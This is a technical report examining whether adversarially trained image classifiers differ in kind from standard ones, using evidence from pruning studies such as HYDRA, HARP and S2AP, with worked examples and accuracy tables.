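# Whether adversarial training produces a different kind of neural network: the evidence from pruning

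## Adversarial training, pruning and what a difference in kind would be

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A trained image classifier can label new photographs with high accuracy and still fail on a photograph that someone has altered too slightly to see. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered images instead of, or alongside, the originals. Below, a robust network is one trained adversarially, and a standard network is one trained only on unaltered inputs.

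Robust networks resist attack better than standard ones because they are trained to do so. It is a separate question whether they also differ internally and, if so, whether the difference is one of kind or only of degree. One way to investigate this is to prune each network, removing parts of it to see what stops working.

### Adversarial examples and the two training objectives

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for deep networks. They took an image and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a valid image the classifier gave that label. They approximated this change numerically because finding it exactly is hard, and they succeeded for every image in every network they studied. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten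 digits, alterations of about 0.06, computed for the specific network, caused it to misclassify every image, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the images correctly classified.

Most later work sets a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget ε, and looks for the most damaging change within it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits how much each pixel can change, while under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

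Standard training minimises the average loss over the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the worst loss within the budget takes the place of the ordinary one:

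$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses the change δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer chooses the weights that minimize that maximum. When ε = 0, δ must be zero, so the adversarial objective is the same as the standard training objective.

Exact computation of the inner maximum is impractical for networks of ordinary size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated it with a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues adopted, takes several smaller steps and corrects each one:

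$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its nearest edge. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, so it may range from 112 to 128, and the attack's random starting point puts it at 127. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, brightening it raises the loss, so the pixel moves up to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient is negative, the pixel moves down to 125, which is within its range. All pixels move at once, and the next step recomputes the gradient at the new image. After the seventh step, the altered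 image replaces the original in an otherwise ordinary weight update.

This procedure isn't guaranteed to find the true worst case, but experiments suggest that it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the two must be reported together. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack within the same budget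 can only find more failures.

Results have improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests all entries with the same four attacks. At ε = 8/255, they average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of standard networks with the same or a closely related architecture. An experimenter who prunes a robust and a standard network side by side therefore nearly always starts with unequal clean accuracies, and has to compare each result with that network's own starting point.

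Mądry and colleagues found that a small network that learned its task well under standard training could end up giving the same answer for every image under PGD training. A robust decision boundary has to stay some distance from every training point, which makes it more complicated. Robust networks should therefore have fewer weights to spare, and in most experiments they have been harder to prune.

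### What pruning removes

Pruning sets chosen parts of a network to zero. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of the field, describe it with a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros as long as the list of weights. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask leaves a sub-network. If the network has *p* weights and the target sparsity is *s*, the mask may keep *k* = *p*(1 − *s*) of them, and the ideal mask is the one that gives the lowest loss:

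$$m^*=\arg\min_{\|m\|_0\le k}\;\sum_i L(\theta\odot m,\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so every practical method is a shortcut, and the choice of shortcut affects the outcome.

One choice in pruning is what to remove. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights, while structured pruning deletes whole units, such as the filters of a convolutional network, each of which detects one pattern across the image. Unstructured pruning usually preserves performance better at the same sparsity, because it can keep the useful part of a filter. Piras and colleagues identified 26 methods for pruning robust networks, of which 21 can remove single weights and 13 can remove whole units.

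Experimenters also have to choose a criterion for which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Random deletion ignores the weights' values, so it measures how much the network depends on a typical part rather than on its least useful parts. A third approach learns a score for each weight. In Sehwag, Wang and colleagues' *HYDRA* (2020), the weights stay fixed while the scores train. The network makes its predictions with only the top-scoring weights, and gradient descent then updates all the scores, including those of weights currently switched off. After pruning of 99% of its connections and fine-tuning, a robust CIFAR-10 network reached 73.2% clean and 41.7% robust accuracy with learned scores, compared with 63.2% and 34.1% with magnitude pruning. An experiment that uses only magnitude pruning may therefore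 understate how small a working sub-network can be.

Pruning alone measures how much of the existing computation survives, whereas pruning followed by retraining measures how well the remaining connections can learn the task again. Retraining can also harm robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment on a robust network in which fine-tuning after structured pruning made robustness fall much faster, relative to clean accuracy, than pruning alone did. The same happened with adversarial fine-tuning.

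Finally, pre-training, choosing the mask and fine-tuning can each use either the clean loss or the worst-case loss, and the combinations are not interchangeable. For instance, using the worst-case loss to choose a mask for a standard network means searching that network for a robust part.

Published results conflict, as might be expected with so many choices. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed studies of pruning without adversarial training and found both harm and benefit to robustness. The two studies that reported a benefit retrained their networks and did not test them against PGD, so they showed the benefit only against weaker attacks. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) also attributes the disagreement to differences in what researchers prune, when they prune it,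 which criterion they use and what kind of training comes before pruning.

### Pruning four weights by hand

A small linear classifier can show how pruning and robustness interact. Its weights are *w* = (4, −3, 2, 1), and it has no constant term. It multiplies each input value by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the class +1 if the sum is positive. For an input of class +1, this sum is the clean margin.

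An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift each input value by ε against the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, so the worst-case margin is the clean margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm). Here the absolute weights sum to 10, so with ε = 0.4 the attacker can reduce the margin by 4.0.

Input A = (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has a clean margin of 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.5 and a worst-case margin of 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5, so the attack succeeds. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity deletes the weights 2 and 1. The clean margin drops to 3.2, but the remaining absolute weights sum to 7, so the attacker can reduce the margin by at most 2.8. The worst-case margin rises to 0.4, which makes the classifier robust on this input. On input B = (0.5, −0.2, 0.6, 0.7), also of class +1, pruning has the opposite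 effect.

| Input | Clean margin before | Worst-case margin before | Clean margin after | Worst-case margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | −0.2 |

The same arithmetic explains both rows. Deleting a weight removes both its contribution to the clean margin and the attacker's chance to exploit it. The worst-case margin therefore rises if the input value supports the correct class by less than ε, and falls if it supports it by more. In A, the two deleted weights acted on values of 0.1, well below ε, while in B they acted on values of 0.6 and 0.7. So the size of a weight alone does not determine whether deleting it helps robustness, and pruning can help or hurt even in a four-weight model. The example illustrates a mechanism but does not predict how deep networks behave, because they have many layers and their worst case cannot be computed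 exactly.

### Why deletion works as a probe

Engineers prune networks to save memory and computing time. Pruning also helps compare robust and standard networks, because it tests which weights a network's behaviour depends on. If a network behaves the same after losing half its weights, its behaviour did not depend on that half, at least while the other half was in place.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) is a good precedent for using deletion in this way, because deletion revealed a difference between networks that training accuracy did not show. The researchers switched off growing numbers of units in trained networks and plotted the remaining accuracy. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on true labels, although all had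 started from nearly perfect training accuracy. Among 200 networks of identical architecture trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. The 200 networks even seemed to fall into separate regimes, though Morcos and colleagues thought this might be an artefact of the optimisation.

They also found that networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off a fraction of the units during training, tolerated deletions up to about that fraction. Beyond it, the dropout networks that had memorised shuffled labels failed quickly. A network can withstand the loss of units by holding several copies of the same information, so tolerance to deletion may reflect duplication rather than unused units.

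The outcome matters for interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, because researchers often develop a method on one sort of network and want to use it on another. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), for example, presents a method that explains a class through typical image fragments. It tests the method by combining such fragments into a new picture and checking whether the network assigns the picture to that class. The test succeeded for 71.0% of classes on a standard ResNet50, a common image classifier, and for 42.9% on a robust one. Robustness itself may explain part of the drop, since a picture assembled to produce a chosen answer is also a kind of attack.

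Other evidence suggests that robust networks may be easier to interpret. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this is because features in robust networks overlap less within a layer. The advantage may not extend beyond images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other types of data. If robust and standard networks differ in kind, a method that works on standard networks needs fresh validation on robust ones, but some extrapolation is reasonable if they differ in degree.

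### Three tests of a difference in kind

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) wrote that robust classifiers learn "fundamentally different feature representations" than standard ones. They gave no criterion for "fundamentally", and the pruning literature does not define a difference in kind either, so the three tests below are this report's own working definitions.

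A measure of a network's internal make-up passes the **separation** test if a single threshold puts all robust networks on one side and all standard networks on the other. One such measure is the share of weights that one can delete before clean accuracy falls by five points. A difference between averages is not enough, because the two groups may still overlap widely. Robust accuracy does not count, because adversarial training aims at it directly. The sample has to include different architectures and datasets, because a threshold found on ten copies of one network may fail on another architecture.

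**Discontinuity** would mean that the measure jumps as ε rises from zero. For fixed weights, the worst-case loss that training minimizes departs smoothly from the clean loss as ε grows, but the trained weights could still change abruptly. Testing this requires training networks at very small values of ε, which few experimenters do.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) comes closer than most studies to testing for a difference in kind, because it varies the attack strength used in training. It uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. The attack alters the vectors that represent words, and the training budgets were 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the typical length of these vectors. A ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 nats. When half the training loss came from attacked inputs, the rise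 was 0.494, 0.413 and 0.362 nats at the three budgets. Most of the change lies between zero and 5%, where there are no intermediate models, so a jump there would look the same as a steep slope. These figures measure robustness rather than internal structure, but the same gap affects any other measure taken on these models.

**Derivation.** The last test is whether deleting weights, without changing those that remain, can turn one sort of network into the other. Sehwag and colleagues searched for such a deletion by training a network on the clean loss, then choosing the mask with a robust loss and leaving out fine-tuning. Success would suggest that the standard network already contained the robust one. However, the search for the mask uses adversarial inputs and can itself act partly as training. Earlier research that Sehwag and colleagues build on had also found sub-networks with high clean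 accuracy inside networks with random weights, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that a random network and a trained classifier are of the same kind. A derivation result therefore needs a random network of the same size as a control.

The tests can give conflicting results. Suppose all networks trained at ε = 8/255 fall on one side of a threshold and all standard networks on the other, while networks trained at 1/255 fill the space between. An experiment with only the larger budget would show a clean separation, but the full sweep would show no jump, so the difference would be better described as a large one in degree.

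## Removing weights from standard and robust networks

The simplest way to compare robust and standard networks is to delete the same share of weights from each and measure the loss of accuracy. In most experiments the robust network loses more. One reason may be that it depends on more of its weights. Another may be that researchers designed the usual pruning rules for standard networks, so the rules remove the wrong weights from a robust one. Better pruning rules help to separate these explanations, because any part of the gap that they eliminate was caused by the old rule.

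### Fewer weights near zero

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 16 layers of weights, after standard and adversarial training. They compared the networks at full, half and quarter size. The robust networks had fewer weights at or near zero, and their clean and robust accuracy both fell as the networks shrank. Ye and colleagues inferred that a robust network would be harder to prune.

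That inference is natural for magnitude pruning, because if few weights are close to zero, many of those it deletes at high sparsity will be fairly large. But the plots alone are weak evidence. This VGG-16 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard range, so multiplying all the weights of a convolutional layer by ten leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged, even though far fewer weights then lie near zero. Magnitude pruning within a layer depends only on the relative sizes of the layer's weights, and other pruning rules need not depend on size at all. The spread of the weights also varies with the dataset, according to *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025).

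### Early pruning experiments

In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) took a robust VGG-16 with 81.6% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and deleted its smallest weights without retraining. Robust accuracy had dropped by a twentieth of its original value when 49% of the weights were gone, and clean accuracy had done so at 59%. When they deleted whole filters instead, the same losses occurred at 28% and 34%, respectively. They concluded that robustness is almost as stable as clean accuracy. At 90% sparsity, both accuracies were 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

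These figures compare two accuracies of one robust network, so they don't show how a standard network would fare. The same paper reports results for both standard and robust networks that were pruned by whole filters and then fine-tuned. As pruning rose from 50% to 90%, the clean accuracy of a standard VGG-16 fell by 4.9 points, from 93.8% to 88.9%. The clean accuracy of the robust VGG-16 fell by 11.5 points, from 80.5% to 69.0%, while its robust accuracy fell by only 3.7 points.

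Such a comparison is fair only if each network is fine-tuned on the loss it was trained with. When Sehwag and colleagues instead fine-tuned the robust VGG-16 on the clean loss, at 90% filter pruning, it in effect became a standard network, with 86.4% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Another approach is to train networks that are sparse from the start instead of pruning them. Sehwag and colleagues did this in an appendix to the 2020 HYDRA paper, using VGG4, a small network with 0.46 million weights. Compared with full networks, standard networks at 75% sparsity kept 92% of their clean accuracy, while robust networks kept 79% of their robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 74% at ε = 8/255. The gap narrowed in larger networks, but robust accuracy still fell faster than clean accuracy.

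Robust accuracy at a budget of zero is the same as clean accuracy, so the three figures form a series of 92%, 79% and 74% at budgets of 0, 2 and 8. The series falls most steeply between 0 and 2, but as in Elimadi's experiment with GPT-2, we can't tell whether there is a jump without networks in between.

A small network trained from scratch may also fail to learn a solution that it has enough weights to represent. Ye and colleagues found this with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The smallest version reached 98.25% clean accuracy under standard training. Under adversarial training it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, the same as answering "one" every time. But when they adversarially trained a version four times as wide and pruned it to the smallest size, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. The small network could therefore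 represent a robust classifier, even though adversarial training from scratch almost never found one. They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimisers and ten random seeds, and only two combinations ever succeeded.

During training, their pruning method keeps a sparse copy of the network alongside the full one. It alternates between training the full network on attacked images, with a penalty for differing from the copy, and rebuilding the copy by keeping only the largest weights or filters. The weights that will be deleted thus shrink gradually, which gives the rest of the network time to adjust.

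The difference was smaller for a residual network on CIFAR-10. Cutting the width by a factor of 16 reduced the clean accuracy of standard networks by 10.6 points, from 94.80% to 84.23%. Robust networks trained from scratch at the two widths differed by 25.6 points, but pruning the wide robust network to the small size lowered accuracy by only 18.5 points. More than a quarter of the 25.6-point gap therefore came from training the small network from scratch instead of pruning a wide one, and the same effect probably explains part of the VGG4 gap.

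### How HYDRA chooses weights

HYDRA replaces the assumption that small weights matter least with a search. The search starts from a network that has already gone through adversarial training, and gives each weight θᵢ a score:

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs to each unit of the layer, and the maximum is over all weights in that layer. If each filter covers 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels, *n* is 576 and the square root is about 0.10. A weight half the size of the largest in its layer then starts with a score of about 0.05. Since the scores are proportional to the weights, ranking by score at this stage gives the same order as magnitude pruning.

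The search then makes 20 passes through the training images while the weights stay fixed. For each batch, PGD attacks the network with only the top-scoring *k* weights switched on, and the attacked images determine the loss *L*. Switching a weight on or off is an abrupt change without a usable gradient, so the method treats the switch as if it were continuous. The size of each score then changes in proportion to

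$$-\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_i m_i)}$$

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the weight is on and 0 if it is off. For a weight that is off, this is approximately the amount by which the adversarial loss would fall if it were on. For a weight that is on, it is approximately the amount by which the loss would rise without it. A small weight that helps against attacks can therefore overtake a larger one that does not.

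At 99% pruning, HYDRA keeps the top-scoring 1% of the weights in every layer and deletes the rest, leaving about 153,000 of VGG-16's 15.3 million weights. It then fine-tunes these on the adversarial loss for another 100 passes through the training data, starting from the values they had before pruning.

The 99% pruning results in the previous section came from a VGG-16 that had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy before pruning. Magnitude pruning lowered its robust accuracy by 17.8 points and HYDRA lowered it by 10.2, so HYDRA avoided about 43% of the loss. It avoided the same share at 90% pruning, where magnitude pruning lowered robust accuracy by only 4.2 points.

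HYDRA's starting scores are essential. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores, HYDRA did worse than magnitude pruning with 90% or 95% of the weights removed, and only slightly better with 99% removed. The search is therefore best understood as a correction to magnitude pruning, and a weight's size must be informative even in a robust network. Consistent with this, HYDRA also deletes most of the weights closest to zero, but it keeps some fairly small weights in place of larger ones.

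The effect of pruning also depends on the network's original size. WideResNet-28-10, a much wider residual network, lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy at 90% pruning. Robust networks can therefore have many spare weights if they are large enough, so any threshold for the separation test would have to account for size.

### The same rules applied to standard networks

The VGG-16 results above show how much the rule matters, but the table they come from includes no standard networks. Another appendix to the HYDRA paper reports results for magnitude pruning and HYDRA on standard networks of the same architectures. The table below shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each network lost at 99% pruning. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and WideResNet-28-4 is a narrower relative of the network just mentioned.

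| Network and dataset | Standard, magnitude | Robust, magnitude | Standard, HYDRA | Robust, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 19.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 2.3 | 40.1 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 2.5 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 11.3 |

The robust network lost more accuracy than the standard one in every pair, under both pruning rules. On CIFAR-10, the excess loss was 10.5 points with magnitude pruning and 4.8 with HYDRA for VGG-16, and 12.4 and 5.4 for WideResNet-28-4, so a little under half of it remained with HYDRA. For VGG-16 on SVHN, where magnitude pruning had been exceptionally damaging, only about a seventh remained. For WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN, the excess was slightly larger with HYDRA, but robust accuracy was also 7.1 points higher than with magnitude pruning, in exchange for some clean accuracy.

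For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, replacing magnitude pruning with HYDRA recovered 51% of the clean accuracy that the robust network had lost and 48% of what the standard network had lost. The robust network still lost about twice as much as the standard one. If magnitude pruning were unsuited to robust networks in particular, a better rule should have helped the robust network much more. The VGG-16 result on SVHN does fit that explanation, so whether magnitude pruning is the problem seems to depend on the dataset.

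The CIFAR-10 comparison has a weakness because the robust networks were trained on 500,000 additional images with machine-assigned labels. They may therefore differ from the standard networks in their data as well as in their training objective.

### How much to delete from each layer

HYDRA deletes the same share of weights from every layer. This restriction now looks like a large part of the problem, and later methods dropped it.

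The best evidence comes from the benchmark that Piras and colleagues built for their 2024 survey, published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025. They ran 11 published pruning methods on two architectures and two datasets, producing 168 pruned networks, and tested them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone. Retesting was necessary because only 9 of the 26 methods in the survey had originally been tested with AutoAttack. Where they could compare results, the robust accuracies in the original papers were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than in the new tests.

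The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 before and after deleting 99% of individual weights. A dash means the benchmark lists no unpruned network for that method.

| Method | ResNet-18, unpruned | ResNet-18, pruned | VGG-16, unpruned | VGG-16, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, without layer-wise shares | – | 30.0 | – | 27.5 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 37.0 | – | 33.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | 44.4 | 37.2 | 41.6 | 31.3 |
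| HYDRA | 46.9 | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.6 |
| FlyingBird | – | 42.0 | – | 40.5 |
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 42.0 |

LAMP is a formula that sets how much to delete from each layer, with almost no extra computation. It still deletes the smallest weights within each layer and involves no search on attacked images. On ResNet-18, it improved robust accuracy over plain magnitude pruning by 6.9 points, compared with 8.8 for HYDRA. On VGG-16, the gains were 5.6 points for LAMP and 8.0 for HYDRA. Most of what HYDRA gained by learning which weights to keep therefore seems to have been achievable by spreading the deletions better across layers. The exact proportions are uncertain because the methods may have started from different trained networks.

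HARP and FlyingBird performed best and were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy on both architectures at 99% pruning. Both allow sparsity to differ between layers. HARP learns scores as HYDRA does, but it also learns how much to delete from each layer. FlyingBird still uses magnitude to decide what to delete. During adversarial training, it repeatedly deletes the smallest weights and restores deleted ones where the gradient is largest.

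HARP lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 3.1 on VGG-16, at most about half of what HYDRA lost. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ResNet-18 and fell by 0.8 on VGG-16. A robust network can therefore lose 99% of its weights and keep more than 90% of its robust accuracy, which few people would have predicted from the 2019 experiments. However, the ranking of the methods depends on the perturbation size. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird around the usual 8/255, and HYDRA against large ones.

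### Stabilising the search for a mask

Methods based on scores have another weakness. If a weight lies just below the cut-off, a tiny change in its score can swap it with a weight just above. The mask can therefore keep changing during the search, and the final choice may owe something to chance. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, address this by looking for scores that still give a good mask after a small disturbance:

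$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,k)\big)$$

*M* is the mask that keeps the *k* highest scores, and *z* is the disturbance. In each layer *l*, the length of the disturbance is at most a fraction γ of the length of the score vector. Most experiments used a γ between 0.1% and 0.75%. The formula has the same form as adversarial training, with an attack on the scores added to the attack on the images.

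At each step, S2AP attacks the images as HYDRA does. It then shifts the scores a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It uses that gradient to update the scores, then undoes the shift. S2AP can be added to HYDRA or HARP, and it lengthened the search by 6% to 18%. During fine-tuning, it applies similar shifts to the surviving weights.

S2AP sometimes improved the masks a great deal. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% pruning, robust accuracy before fine-tuning was 24.2% with HARP's mask and 36.4% when S2AP was added. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 41.4% and 42.0%, removing nearly all of the difference. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore fairly weak evidence of which original weights mattered, and a study of the network's existing computation should also report accuracy before fine-tuning.

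Across three architectures on CIFAR-10, S2AP changed the final robust accuracy at 99% pruning by between −0.3 and +1.1 points. Several of these changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. All are smaller than the difference between implementations of HARP, which reached 42.2% on ResNet-18 in these experiments and 45.5% in the benchmark, with the same dataset and sparsity.

At 90% pruning, ResNet-18 with HARP and S2AP had 50.3% robust accuracy, slightly more than the unpruned network's 49.4%. The pruned network had 100 additional passes of training, so this does not show that removing weights improves robustness. But it does suggest that a good pruning rule can remove 90% of a robust network's weights with little or no loss of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

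On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pruning still lowers accuracy substantially. Piras and colleagues started from a robust ResNet-50 with 60.3% clean and 36.8% robust accuracy. At 99% pruning, HARP reduced these to 28.7% and 12.9%, and adding S2AP raised them to 34.2% and 15.8%, still less than half of the original robust accuracy. Almost all of these experiments use convolutional networks. The S2AP paper includes one vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, but prunes it only moderately.

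### How much of the gap survives

In the S2AP paper, Piras and colleagues also ran the same pruning rules for standard training, using the clean loss instead of the adversarial one for both pruning and fine-tuning. They don't report these networks' accuracy before pruning, so the comparison starts at 80% sparsity, the lowest they used. The table shows the points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 between 80% and 99% sparsity, without S2AP.

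| Network and rule | Clean loss: clean accuracy | Adversarial loss: clean accuracy | Adversarial loss: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 4.7 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 2.4 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 5.1 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The robust networks lost less clean accuracy than the standard ones in every row, which reverses the usual result. The pattern is the same with S2AP. This contradicts the HYDRA paper, where robust networks always lost more clean accuracy, although that paper measured the loss from the unpruned network. The most likely explanation is that a robust network can lose performance either by making more mistakes on ordinary images or by becoming easier to attack while keeping its clean accuracy. Details of the training procedure may determine which happens, so clean accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to how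 much pruning a robust network tolerates.

The gap remains when each network is judged by the task it was trained for. In every row, the robust networks lost more robust accuracy than the standard networks lost clean accuracy, though such rankings are affected by how the loss is measured. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the pruning rule. Going from HYDRA to HARP reduced it from 6.8 to 4.2 points on ResNet-18 and from 6.3 to 2.6 on VGG-16, leaving roughly 60% and 40% of it. Going from magnitude pruning to HYDRA had earlier left a little under half of the excess loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. These proportions can't be multiplied because they come from different experiments and measures, but each better rule has removed a large part of the gap and none has removed all of it. A still better rule might reduce it further.

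The remaining gap between robust and standard networks may not come from adversarial training itself. Classifying images correctly under attack is harder than classifying them unaltered, and a harder task may simply need more weights. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* trained one network on an easy task and another on a hard one, then removed the smallest weights step by step without retraining. Both networks started with high accuracy, but the one trained on the hard task lost it much faster. The result was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. If difficulty also explains the gap between robust and standard networks, the difference is one of degree, because standard networks trained on easy and hard tasks differ in the same way.

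The same experiment showed a more abrupt difference between the easy and hard tasks when the researchers replaced every remaining weight with its sign, keeping only the pattern of positive and negative connections. On the easy task, pruning sometimes improved the accuracy of this simplified network. On the hard task, the simplified network started near chance accuracy, then improved sharply as pruning went on, and at some sparsities it outperformed the pruned network with its original weights. A sharp transition under pruning can therefore come with a change in task difficulty alone, so finding one in robust networks would not by itself show that they are of a different kind.

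## Whether pruning alone can make a standard network robust

With a good pruning rule, a robust network can lose most of its weights and stay robust. The derivation test is whether deleting weights from a standard network, without changing the rest, can make it robust. Ordinary pruning does not achieve this. Searching for a suitable mask comes much closer, but the same search also works in networks with random weights, so its success is weaker evidence about standard training than it first seems.

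### The argument that sparse networks are more robust

Fewer weights leave fewer paths along which a change in the input can reach the output, so pruning might be expected to help against attacks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, made this argument precise. They started from a known guarantee that no change to an input *x* smaller than γ can alter the prediction:

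$$\gamma(x)=\min_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{g_{\hat y}(x)-g_k(x)}{L_k(x)}$$

Here *g*ₖ is the network's score for class *k*, and ŷ is the class it predicts. The numerator is the predicted class's lead over class *k*. The denominator, *L*ₖ, is the fastest rate at which that lead can change in the neighbourhood of *x*, and the guarantee holds only there. If the lead is 6 and *L*ₖ is 3, the safe distance is 2.

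Guo and colleagues proved that randomly deleting weights lowers an upper bound on the expected value of *L*ₖ, but deletion can also shrink the lead, which the proof does not cover. If pruning reduces *L*ₖ from 3 to 2 and the lead from 6 to 5, the safe distance grows from 2 to 2.5. If the lead falls to 3 instead, the safe distance shrinks to 1.5. The four-weight classifier in the first section showed the same trade-off. The theorem therefore suggests why pruning might help, but doesn't prove that it does.

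Guo and colleagues tested two networks for MNIST digits and two for CIFAR-10. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of each network's remaining weights and retrained it on unaltered images. Robustness rose at first and then fell sharply, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images fell.

### Conflicting results from ordinary pruning

Guo and colleagues also tested two very sparse networks that were already public. The first was a fully connected MNIST network with 98.2% of its weights removed. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, was 38.2%, compared with 26.6% for the full network. But a smaller average ℓ2 change was enough to fool it (1.11 instead of 1.39), so it was less robust by that measure. The second, a convolutional network with 99.1% of its weights removed, was less robust than the full network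 by both measures.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, deleted 98% of the weights of a small convolutional MNIST network in one step and retrained it. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.0%, but FGSM accuracy fell from 70.3% to 47.1% at ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' result for their very sparse convolutional network, so much of the apparent conflict comes from how far each team pruned. The workshop paper is also limited evidence by itself, and Pavlitska and colleagues write that it remained unpublished for that reason.

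Removing whole filters or layers has given small gains in robustness. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed 10% of the filters from ResNet56, a 56-layer residual network, and fine-tuned it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under FGSM attack at ε = 8/255 rose from 21.6% to 25.3%. The best of five pruning criteria added 4.3 points, but filter pruning lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain looks larger if the attacker does not know about the pruning. The pruned ResNet56 was about 33% accurate on adversarial images computed on the full network.

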